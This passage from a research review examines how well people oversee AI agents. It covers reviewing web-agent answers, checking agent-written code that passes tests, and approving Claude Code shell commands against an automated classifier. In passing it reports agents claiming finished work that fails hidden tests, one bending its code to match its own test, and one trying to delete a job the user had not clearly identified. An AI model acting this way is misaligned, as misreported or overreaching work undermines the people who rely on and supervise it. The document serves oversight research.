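| Judgement | Ordinary display | Average confidence | New display | Average confidence |
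|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |

People missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The only difference was that nobody using the new display rejected a right answer.

When people missed an error, they were 1.18 points more confident on the seven-point scale with the new interface than with the ordinary one. The effect is large (g = 0.85), although the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. People using the ordinary interface were much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. This difference disappeared with the new interface, so a company that asked reviewers to get a second opinion whenever they felt unsure would lose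 much of the benefit of that rule.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be partly responsible. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, again treating a reasonable process as evidence of a correct answer. People also tended to check things that have a clear answer. Nine of the 12 participants checked calculations, for instance, but missed errors elsewhere in the run.

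*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found much the same pattern in a separate experiment. It tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half with the tool and half with an ordinary list of source links, and had to correct any they thought were wrong. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Their average confidence over all the tasks was 6.05 out of 7 with the tool and 4.82 without it. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On wrong answers, accuracy was 68% with the tool and 61% without it, a difference of two correct judgements out of 28.

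This makes the Magentic-UI result more credible, because the participants in this study came from a university rather than a technology firm, and software selected the pages. In the Magentic-UI studies, researchers made the summaries and highlights by hand, so an automated version might do worse. But neither experiment is large enough to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

All the participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked for one technology firm and knew something about agents, so they may have been better at checking an agent's work than most people. They also knew they were being tested. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the gap between the two displays, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Half the answers in the controlled comparison were wrong, so its miss rate doesn't reflect any low-prevalence effect.

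The models are also out of date. The study of the three summaries used an agent that ran on GPT-4o, and the controlled comparison used one that ran on GPT-5.

### Detail or summary

People seem to dislike detail even though they know it matters. In the study of the three summaries, participants ranked the full Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference. Eight of them also ranked the displays by how well each would support checking, and they put the full trace first.

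Most of a trace is irrelevant to the answer. Zhang and colleagues had two people label every step in 96 runs by web agents. An average run had about 12 steps, and a reader needed only three of them to follow or verify the answer. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, scrolling and abandoned searches. In principle, a summary could omit three quarters of the trace without losing anything important.

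It is hard to choose the right quarter. Zhang and colleagues' tool missed 14% of the pages that the human labellers considered evidence. A selection from the trace also can't include pages that the agent should have visited but didn't. One participant in the controlled comparison complained that they could check only "certain facts", not whether the search was complete.

Specification summaries leave out the process, and people using them also had trouble working out how the separate items fitted together. One said the context was "very torn apart". They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation.

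Linking each summary item to the relevant part of the trace is a sensible compromise, and it changed what people read. Everyone in the controlled comparison used the text of the trace at some point, compared with only half in the study of the three summaries. But participants in the controlled comparison still missed 11 wrong answers, so lack of access to the detail was probably not the main obstacle. The links took them to the passages the agent had relied on, but they still had to know what would make those passages wrong.

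An interface can at least show when evidence is missing. One participant preferred the Specification display because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays suggested more confidence than the run justified. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory rather than from a page it had visited. Their tool would show no evidence pages for that answer, which should make a reviewer suspicious.

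### Assumptions nobody stated

Assuming non-residency at the aquarium was a different kind of error from estimating the youth price. The agent had no basis for its estimate, but it copied the non-resident price correctly from the website. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a "task-valid" answer, which satisfies the request as the user wrote it, and a "user-valid" answer, which also fits the user's circumstances. A reviewer who compares the answer with the request and the website can establish only that it is task-valid.

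The agent was also inconsistent about whether the family lived in Washington. It assumed that they did when it used the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, but that they didn't when it used the aquarium's, where residents have to tick a box. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that the official answers to some test questions also follow the easiest route through a website. If agents tend to accept a site's default settings, a reviewer could look for boxes that the agent didn't change, although an ordinary list of actions won't mention them.

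Agents often finish a task without signalling that something was missing from the request. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of the instructions. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the rate at which agents respected the constraint fell by 73 points. Agents therefore tend to stop visibly when the goal is missing but finish with an unreported error when a constraint is missing.

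In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents that write research reports. They removed details such as the time period or the technical terms from research questions and gave both versions to three agents. The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. In most cases the agents showed no sign of detecting that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

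When an agent states its assumptions, the reviewer can at least disagree with them, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies liked having them listed. One said that finding them in the ordinary display meant reading a lot of text. But a list helps only if the reviewer can tell which assumptions matter and what the alternatives are. Wen and colleagues found that answers based on stated assumptions mostly lost more quality than answers from runs in which the agent noticed no gaps. They suggest that agents notice mainly the more serious gaps. If so, a stated assumption is a reason to check the answer more carefully.

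People rarely think of the alternatives themselves. In an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 48 people with some statistical training read analyses of two datasets. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Each dataset had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. Each participant saw a single analysis for one dataset and either three or all nine for the other. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 proposed a specific alternative.

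Participants gave an extreme result less weight when they saw it alongside others. The researchers measured how far people moved from their initial belief towards the displayed result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Seeing several analyses lowered this figure by 0.28, but took over two minutes longer and was more mentally demanding. Increasing the number of analyses from three to nine gave only a small and uncertain further improvement. The analysis shown alone was always the most extreme of the nine in one direction or the other, so a typical result would probably have misled people less.

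For the aquarium, the equivalent would be a short table showing the saving for residents and non-residents on weekdays and weekends. The family would see at once that residency matters. Somebody still has to pick which assumptions to vary, because ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 combinations.

### Standards that change during the run

Some apparently careless checking reflects a change in what the person wants. One participant saw that the agent had returned only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". After seeing what was available, others added dishes from the menu or asked for the results in a different format. When the restaurant's website caused trouble, one person asked for a comparison of several vendors instead.

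Outside the laboratory, too, people often learn what they should have asked by seeing the answer to a different question. Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent. They found 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after reading the answer, and in 176 of them the new version added information.

The controlled comparison avoided this problem by using questions that each had one correct answer, and participants judged tasks that somebody else had written. Its accuracy figures therefore measure how well people find errors against a fixed standard. A checklist written before the run is also fixed, so it can't include a condition the user thinks of halfway through. Three participants disagreed with the assumptions on their screens and would have changed them for their own use. Others asked to edit the requirements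 and have the agent act on the changes, or to return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there.

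## Checking code that passes its tests

A reviewer can check code by running it, which she can't do with a list of ticket prices. A test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Software teams usually run a set of tests before adding a change to their shared code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One shortcut the developers described was treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

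Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the web framework Django that had to convert passwords to text before passing them on. The tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches, or proposed code changes, passed even though they didn't do the conversion.

### How often passing code is wrong

Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 programming tasks, and ran them on 11,041 agent-written patches that had passed the original tests. About one in five (2,184) failed. Some of these may be correct, because a new test can require a detail of the official solution that other correct solutions lack. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, note that Yu and colleagues found this problem in their new tests for 53 of the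 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before the main count. They also describe a human audit of 77 patches that behaved differently from the official solution. The inspectors judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review patches written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written patches that their projects had accepted. Some of their objections were about style rather than errors.

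The agents in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine newer models on programming projects with 5 to 15 stages, each with a time budget of two to four hours. Of the stages that agents reported as complete without mentioning any shortcoming, 57% failed the hidden tests. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine, was 26%. The rates for smaller jobs are probably lower, because a single failed check fails a whole stage. But an agent's report that it has finished is still weak evidence that the code works.

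### Six tasks with a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice such defects. Their analysis covered 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had an obvious defect in the other two. The obvious defects made the automated checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem.

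Participants could see whether the code passed these checks, but not what the checks tested. The code had to pass before they could submit it, and they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reread the task description.

Participants did two rounds of three tasks, one of each kind per round. The order of the kinds varied between participants but was the same in both rounds. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. Smart glasses recorded their eye movements, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and software logged their typing, cursor movements and messages to the agent. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's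 suggestions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
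| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Drops members from any second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |

The rates vary so much between tasks that 39% is a poor guide to silent defects in general. A different choice of defects could have halved or doubled it. The conditions were also easier than ordinary work in some ways. Each task involved only one function, whereas developers who use agents often have far more code waiting for review. And half of the code that passed the checks at the start was faulty, so the low-prevalence effect had little chance to occur. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort.

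People who rated their Python skills higher fixed more defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the link is uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The published counts imply that six people fixed both of their silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed neither. If everyone had a 39% chance of fixing each defect, the expected numbers would be about 6, 17 and 13, so differences between people don't seem to have mattered much.

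### The missing refund

The Billing function adds up what each member of a club owes. Approved charges increase the total, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treats refunds as cancelled charges and ignores them.

Suppose a member has an approved charge of $40. A reviewer who enters this charge gets the correct total, $40. If she adds a cancelled charge of $15, the total correctly stays at $40. This second test is sensible because it checks a rule from the task description, but it can't expose the defect. Only a test with a refund will expose it. If she enters an approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40, the total should be zero, but the code returns $40.

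She could also find the defect by reading the refund code. Either way, she has to consider that refunds might go wrong, look at the right evidence, realise that it shows an error, and repair the code.

### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs and messages to trace how far each review got.

| How the review ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
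| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a test aimed at the task's requirements | 26 |
| Fixed the defect through a generic check or by reading the code | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code further after it had passed its tests. But more than half of the 43 failures came after a generic check, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its work. Rerunning the example won't reveal the Billing defect if the example contains no refund.

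Whether a check is generic or specific is partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher independently labelled about a quarter of the data used to classify people's checks, and the two researchers agreed on 75% of what they both labelled. The counts in the middle of the table are therefore less certain than the number of defects fixed.

Zeng and colleagues point out that when an agent tests its own code, the tests reflect its reading of the requirements, so if it has misread them, the tests will confirm the mistake. In one run, an agent building a mail server reversed the order of two arguments in a command to match a test it had written, although the official specification was in its workspace. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, reports that passing an agent's own final test barely predicts whether the code will pass the benchmark's hidden tests. The successful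 runs that Zeng and colleagues examined differed mainly in using an independent standard, such as an official test suite or the behaviour of the original program. For Billing, a reviewer could work out one member's total by hand.

Another experiment helps explain why people so rarely try the input that would expose a defect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. That is a signal detection d′ of about 0.6, compared with 2 for the hypothetical reviewer who read 1,000 steps.

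Ten other programmers then thought aloud while they judged assertions. When they decided an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example where it would fail (18 of 29 cases). In 14 of those 18 cases, they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. If people look for a counterexample only once they are suspicious, they will seldom look for one in code that seems fine and has passed its checks.

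Programmers also tended to do better when they could match an assertion to the function's description clause by clause. This might be why Billing was easier than Conflicts. In Billing, the rule about refunds is a separate item to look for in the code. The Conflicts defect is a "less than or equal to" sign where "less than" belongs, so a reader who matches the code to the description will still find a comparison of times where she expects one.

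Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first, whereas a vigilance decrement would have made their performance decline. They were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum in the second round, but their checks exposed the defect more often (in 20 cases, up from 15). They were also better at recognising the defect once their checks had exposed it, doing so in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15 in the first round.

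They had practised by then and had seen their first results. One person who had unexpectedly failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback.

### Feeling thorough

People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect in the code. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Sending work to a second reviewer whenever the first rated their confidence at 3 or less would have caught at most nine of the 43 failures. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were also about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, much like the people who checked web agents with the new display.

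Comments describing the assertion didn't make Kaufman and Murali's programmers more accurate either, even when the comments were exact. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made the programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5), but less accurate than exact comments did. An agent's summary of its own code could easily be incomplete in the same way.

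People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people rated themselves 4.14 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

It would be hard to turn this into a warning system, though. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't reliably spend longer or run the code more often than people who rated themselves lower. Even within one person, rated thoroughness correlated only weakly with time spent (0.26). People also rated themselves after finishing, so some may have felt thorough because they had found a defect.

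### Does taking longer help?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This difference doesn't by itself show that slower reviewers catch more, because someone who finds the defect then has to repair it and test the code again, while someone who misses it can stop as soon as she is satisfied. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report separately how long people took to notice the defect, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from this extra work.

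Kaufman and Murali's experiment avoids this complication because people only had to judge the assertions. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it, so catching it took 27% longer. In the coding study the difference was 86%. If noticing a defect took 27% longer there too, that would explain about a minute and a half of the five extra minutes, and repair and retesting would explain the rest. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of task are so different, but it suggests that most of the extra time came after people noticed the defect.

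Even the 27% doesn't prove that slowing down would help, because people who already suspect an error may take extra time to confirm it. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgements took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds), so slower answers weren't more accurate in general.

The individual tasks in the coding study show the same pattern. People fixed the most defects in Billing, which took the least time on average. People who did Conflicts spent two and a half minutes longer, and all but one missed the defect. A few more minutes help little if the reviewer never thinks to test two back-to-back classes.

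### Eyes, hands and heart

If sensors could tell when a reviewer had stopped paying attention, software could prompt her to look again. The most promising sign of attention in Dissanayake and colleagues' data was time spent not typing, which made up 62% of the time on tasks where people fixed the silent defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking. But someone who has found a defect and asked the agent to repair it also stops typing while she waits, so this measure may have the same problem as the time difference.

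Across all the silent-defect tasks, eye tracking recorded 147 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) a minute when people fixed the defect and 167 when they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. The overall difference is therefore probably due to which people succeeded, rather than to how a person's gaze changes during a careful check.

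The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use. None of the watch's heart and breathing measures differed reliably between the three kinds of task, or between fixed and missed defects. Physical arousal declined gradually over the session, perhaps because people got used to the laboratory. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction to something suspicious.

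Body signals may also be less closely related to programmers' performance when an AI does much of the work. *AI Assisted Coding Registered Report* (2026) found that electrodermal activity (how well the skin conducts electricity) correlated with performance when programmers worked without AI but not when they worked with it.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure might therefore make people suspicious until the agent next succeeds.

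The evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases came from only six people, who all received the three kinds of task in the same order. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 11 would run from almost zero to 41%. A test that compared people rather than tasks gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study made many other comparisons. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

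The size of the drop is also odd. When the silent defect came before the visible failure in a round, people fixed 14 of 36, or 39%. If a failure only raised attention for a while, the rate should have fallen back to about 39% afterwards, but it fell to 9%. A success straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, or these six people may have been unlucky or less careful than the rest.

The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups have only 13 fixed defects between them. The missing case probably belongs to the larger group, because a reported p-value of 0.023 fits 13 of 24 but not 12 of 24.

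Differences between tasks make the result harder still to interpret, because the alerting effect seems to come entirely from Equipment and Waitlist. These were the only tasks that appeared in both groups, and the group of six apparently met its silent defects only in them. If so, the totals for each task imply that people fixed about eight of 12 defects in these two tasks right after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 after an intervening success, which is a bigger gap than the headline one. But in Billing and Attendance, people who had just seen a failure apparently fixed about five of 12, while people who hadn't yet seen one in that round fixed about seven of 12.

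A driving experiment offers some indirect evidence that the effect fades quickly. In *How Can I Trust You?*, 20 people rated their trust in an automated car at several points during a drive. Their trust fell after the automation failed, and it was rising again 10 seconds after a second failure ended. But trust is only a rough guide to how carefully somebody checks.

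## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

Reviewing the finished code doesn't reveal everything a coding agent did while writing it. Agents do much of their work through shell commands, which are lines of text that tell the computer to run a program. A shell command can delete a database or upload a password to a public website without leaving any sign in the code. Many coding agents therefore show the user an approval prompt before running a command. Much of the evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic.

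Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, it now normally starts in auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) allows or blocks actions instead. Users who want the approval prompts can switch to Manual mode.

Anthropic's documentation shows a sample prompt with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can answer yes or no, switch to auto mode, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The last choice saves an allow-rule that lets any command beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. Claude Code doesn't ask about most commands that only read, such as listing or searching files.

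### What the user has to know

The command `npm test` looks harmless, but it runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "test", and the agent may have edited that file earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the similar example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs any code in the script. To judge either command, the user has to open a file that the approval prompt doesn't show.

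Small details can also change what a command does. The program `find` normally searches for files, but `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete` deletes the ones it finds. With the option `-L`, the download program `curl` follows redirects, so an address on a trusted site can lead to an untrusted one. `git`, the standard program for tracking changes to code, can run scripts stored in the folder where it is used.

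Other commands are easy to read but dangerous because of facts that aren't on the screen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs running on a group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. To judge that command, the user has to know whether the job is theirs as well as what the command does.

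Prompts usually help little with any of this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial tools show the raw command on a single line, but for file edits the user often gets a preview of the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 and automatic approval in 80. But incident reports can't show how often a prompt prevented harm.

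### What a high approval rate shows

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex.

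A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve commands without checking them. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and one who never looks would approve 100%. Users who refuse 3% of commands refuse 30 in 1,000, so at this base rate they must refuse nearly all of them for reasons other than danger. The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% could also mean that the agent had improved or that different people were using it.

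*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their work with coding agents, including why they intervene. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks, because a task usually has one plan but many commands. If a user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each command, the chance of at least one refusal in 16 commands is about 39%. Users could therefore object to at least one command in a task as often as they object to its plan. A user who rejects a plan may also just want it revised, since Claude Code's option is "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change.

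Users' settings are better evidence that many of them have stopped checking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. (These percentages seem to refer to all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.)

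A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips almost all prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only on an isolated machine, where the agent can't do much damage. The people most tired of prompts may be the most likely to switch them off, so the 97% figure may leave out many of the least careful users.

People who stop approving each command may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

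Interrupting is a reasonable way to correct an agent's poor approach, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes files in a fraction of a second. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

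### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's August article also describes an experiment that tests people's attention more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

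The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6. The rest of the table follows from these four numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

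This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because every approval of a planted command was a mistake. It also suggests that people would add little as a second check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

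The experiment measures only how often people and the classifier caught dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, although Anthropic's earlier tests on its employees' work found that this one blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so it is unclear whether they couldn't tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones or refused only when they were very suspicious. If they refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code users do, their d′ (a measure of how well they told the two apart) would be about 0.8, which is low.

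The article doesn't list the planted commands, but the classifier is probably good at catching "clearly dangerous" ones. When the danger depends on what the user meant, as with "cancel my job", the user has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic found in March that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had misjudged whether the user had agreed to an action. Attentive users might do better relative to the classifier on such commands, but the experiment provides little evidence about this.

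### How much of this was fatigue?

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but the article doesn't say that anyone randomised how many prompts a tester saw before the dangerous command.

Without randomisation, the two groups may have contained different kinds of people. Someone who approves every command immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so quick approvers may have been more common in the late group. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position wouldn't fully solve this, because only people who reached 50 prompts could see it that late. Time spent working could also explain the result, since people who had seen more prompts had probably worked for longer.

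A better test would give all participants the same work and automatically approve routine commands for a randomly chosen half. Both groups would see the dangerous command at the same point, but the group with automatic approval would have answered far fewer prompts by then.

The late figure is probably also based on few people. If the block rate never rose above 17%, at most about 300 testers could have encountered the command after 50 prompts, and only about 15 of them refused it.

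Even if the prompts caused the whole decline, the decline would explain few of the mistakes. If testers had kept blocking commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, avoiding 36 of the 910 mistakes. Most people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts that day.

Some of them may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command. Anthropic's article calls the participants "professional testers" but the caption to its chart calls them "developers", so it is unclear how well they knew the shell. The reason matters because fewer prompts would help people who are tired of them, but not people who can't read a shell command.

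### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers may also have been careless because the code wasn't theirs. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) discusses this problem in earlier laboratory studies of browser security warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

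Knowing about the evaluation could have made people more careful, or it could have convinced them that somebody else had made the environment safe. But for people to match the classifier, 794 of the 910 who approved the command (87%) would have had to refuse it in their own projects, which seems unlikely given the browser studies. The ranking of the classifier above people is therefore more trustworthy than the 13.6% figure, which may well be too low for people working on their own code.

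Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment in the announcement that auto mode would become the default, and in *Running auto mode in production* it advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. Anthropic chose which details of the experiment to publish and left out the commands, the testers' refusals of harmless commands and the timing of the planted prompt, which an outsider would need to check its interpretation.

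The announcement also includes some evidence from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, an AI model found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to production systems that customers rely on.

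### What outsiders have found

No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval won't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. He would prefer agents to have no access to data or tools that could cause harm.

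The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that careless approval is common outside Anthropic's tests. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For any single type the share was lower, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. The share who often approved without close review was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't. This link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents,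 which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. These figures come from developers' own accounts of their habits, and nobody checked how many dangerous commands they let through.

Some evidence also suggests that people approve more of an agent's work over time, but it concerns code instead of commands. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

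Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, partly because the reviewers wrote fewer comments. But better code would also give them less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against better agents as the explanation. However, experience and date are hard to separate because a reviewer's experience always increases with time.

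### Lessons from browser warnings

Web browsers have interrupted people with security questions for much longer than coding agents have, and people don't ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during people's normal browsing in 2013. People clicked through only 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's. For warnings that a website had failed to prove its identity, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

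One likely reason for the difference is that malicious software warnings were almost always correct, while identity warnings often appeared because someone had misconfigured a harmless website. Chrome also repeated identity warnings on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the risk. Claude Code's prompts are more like Chrome's identity warnings, since they appear often and most concern something harmless.

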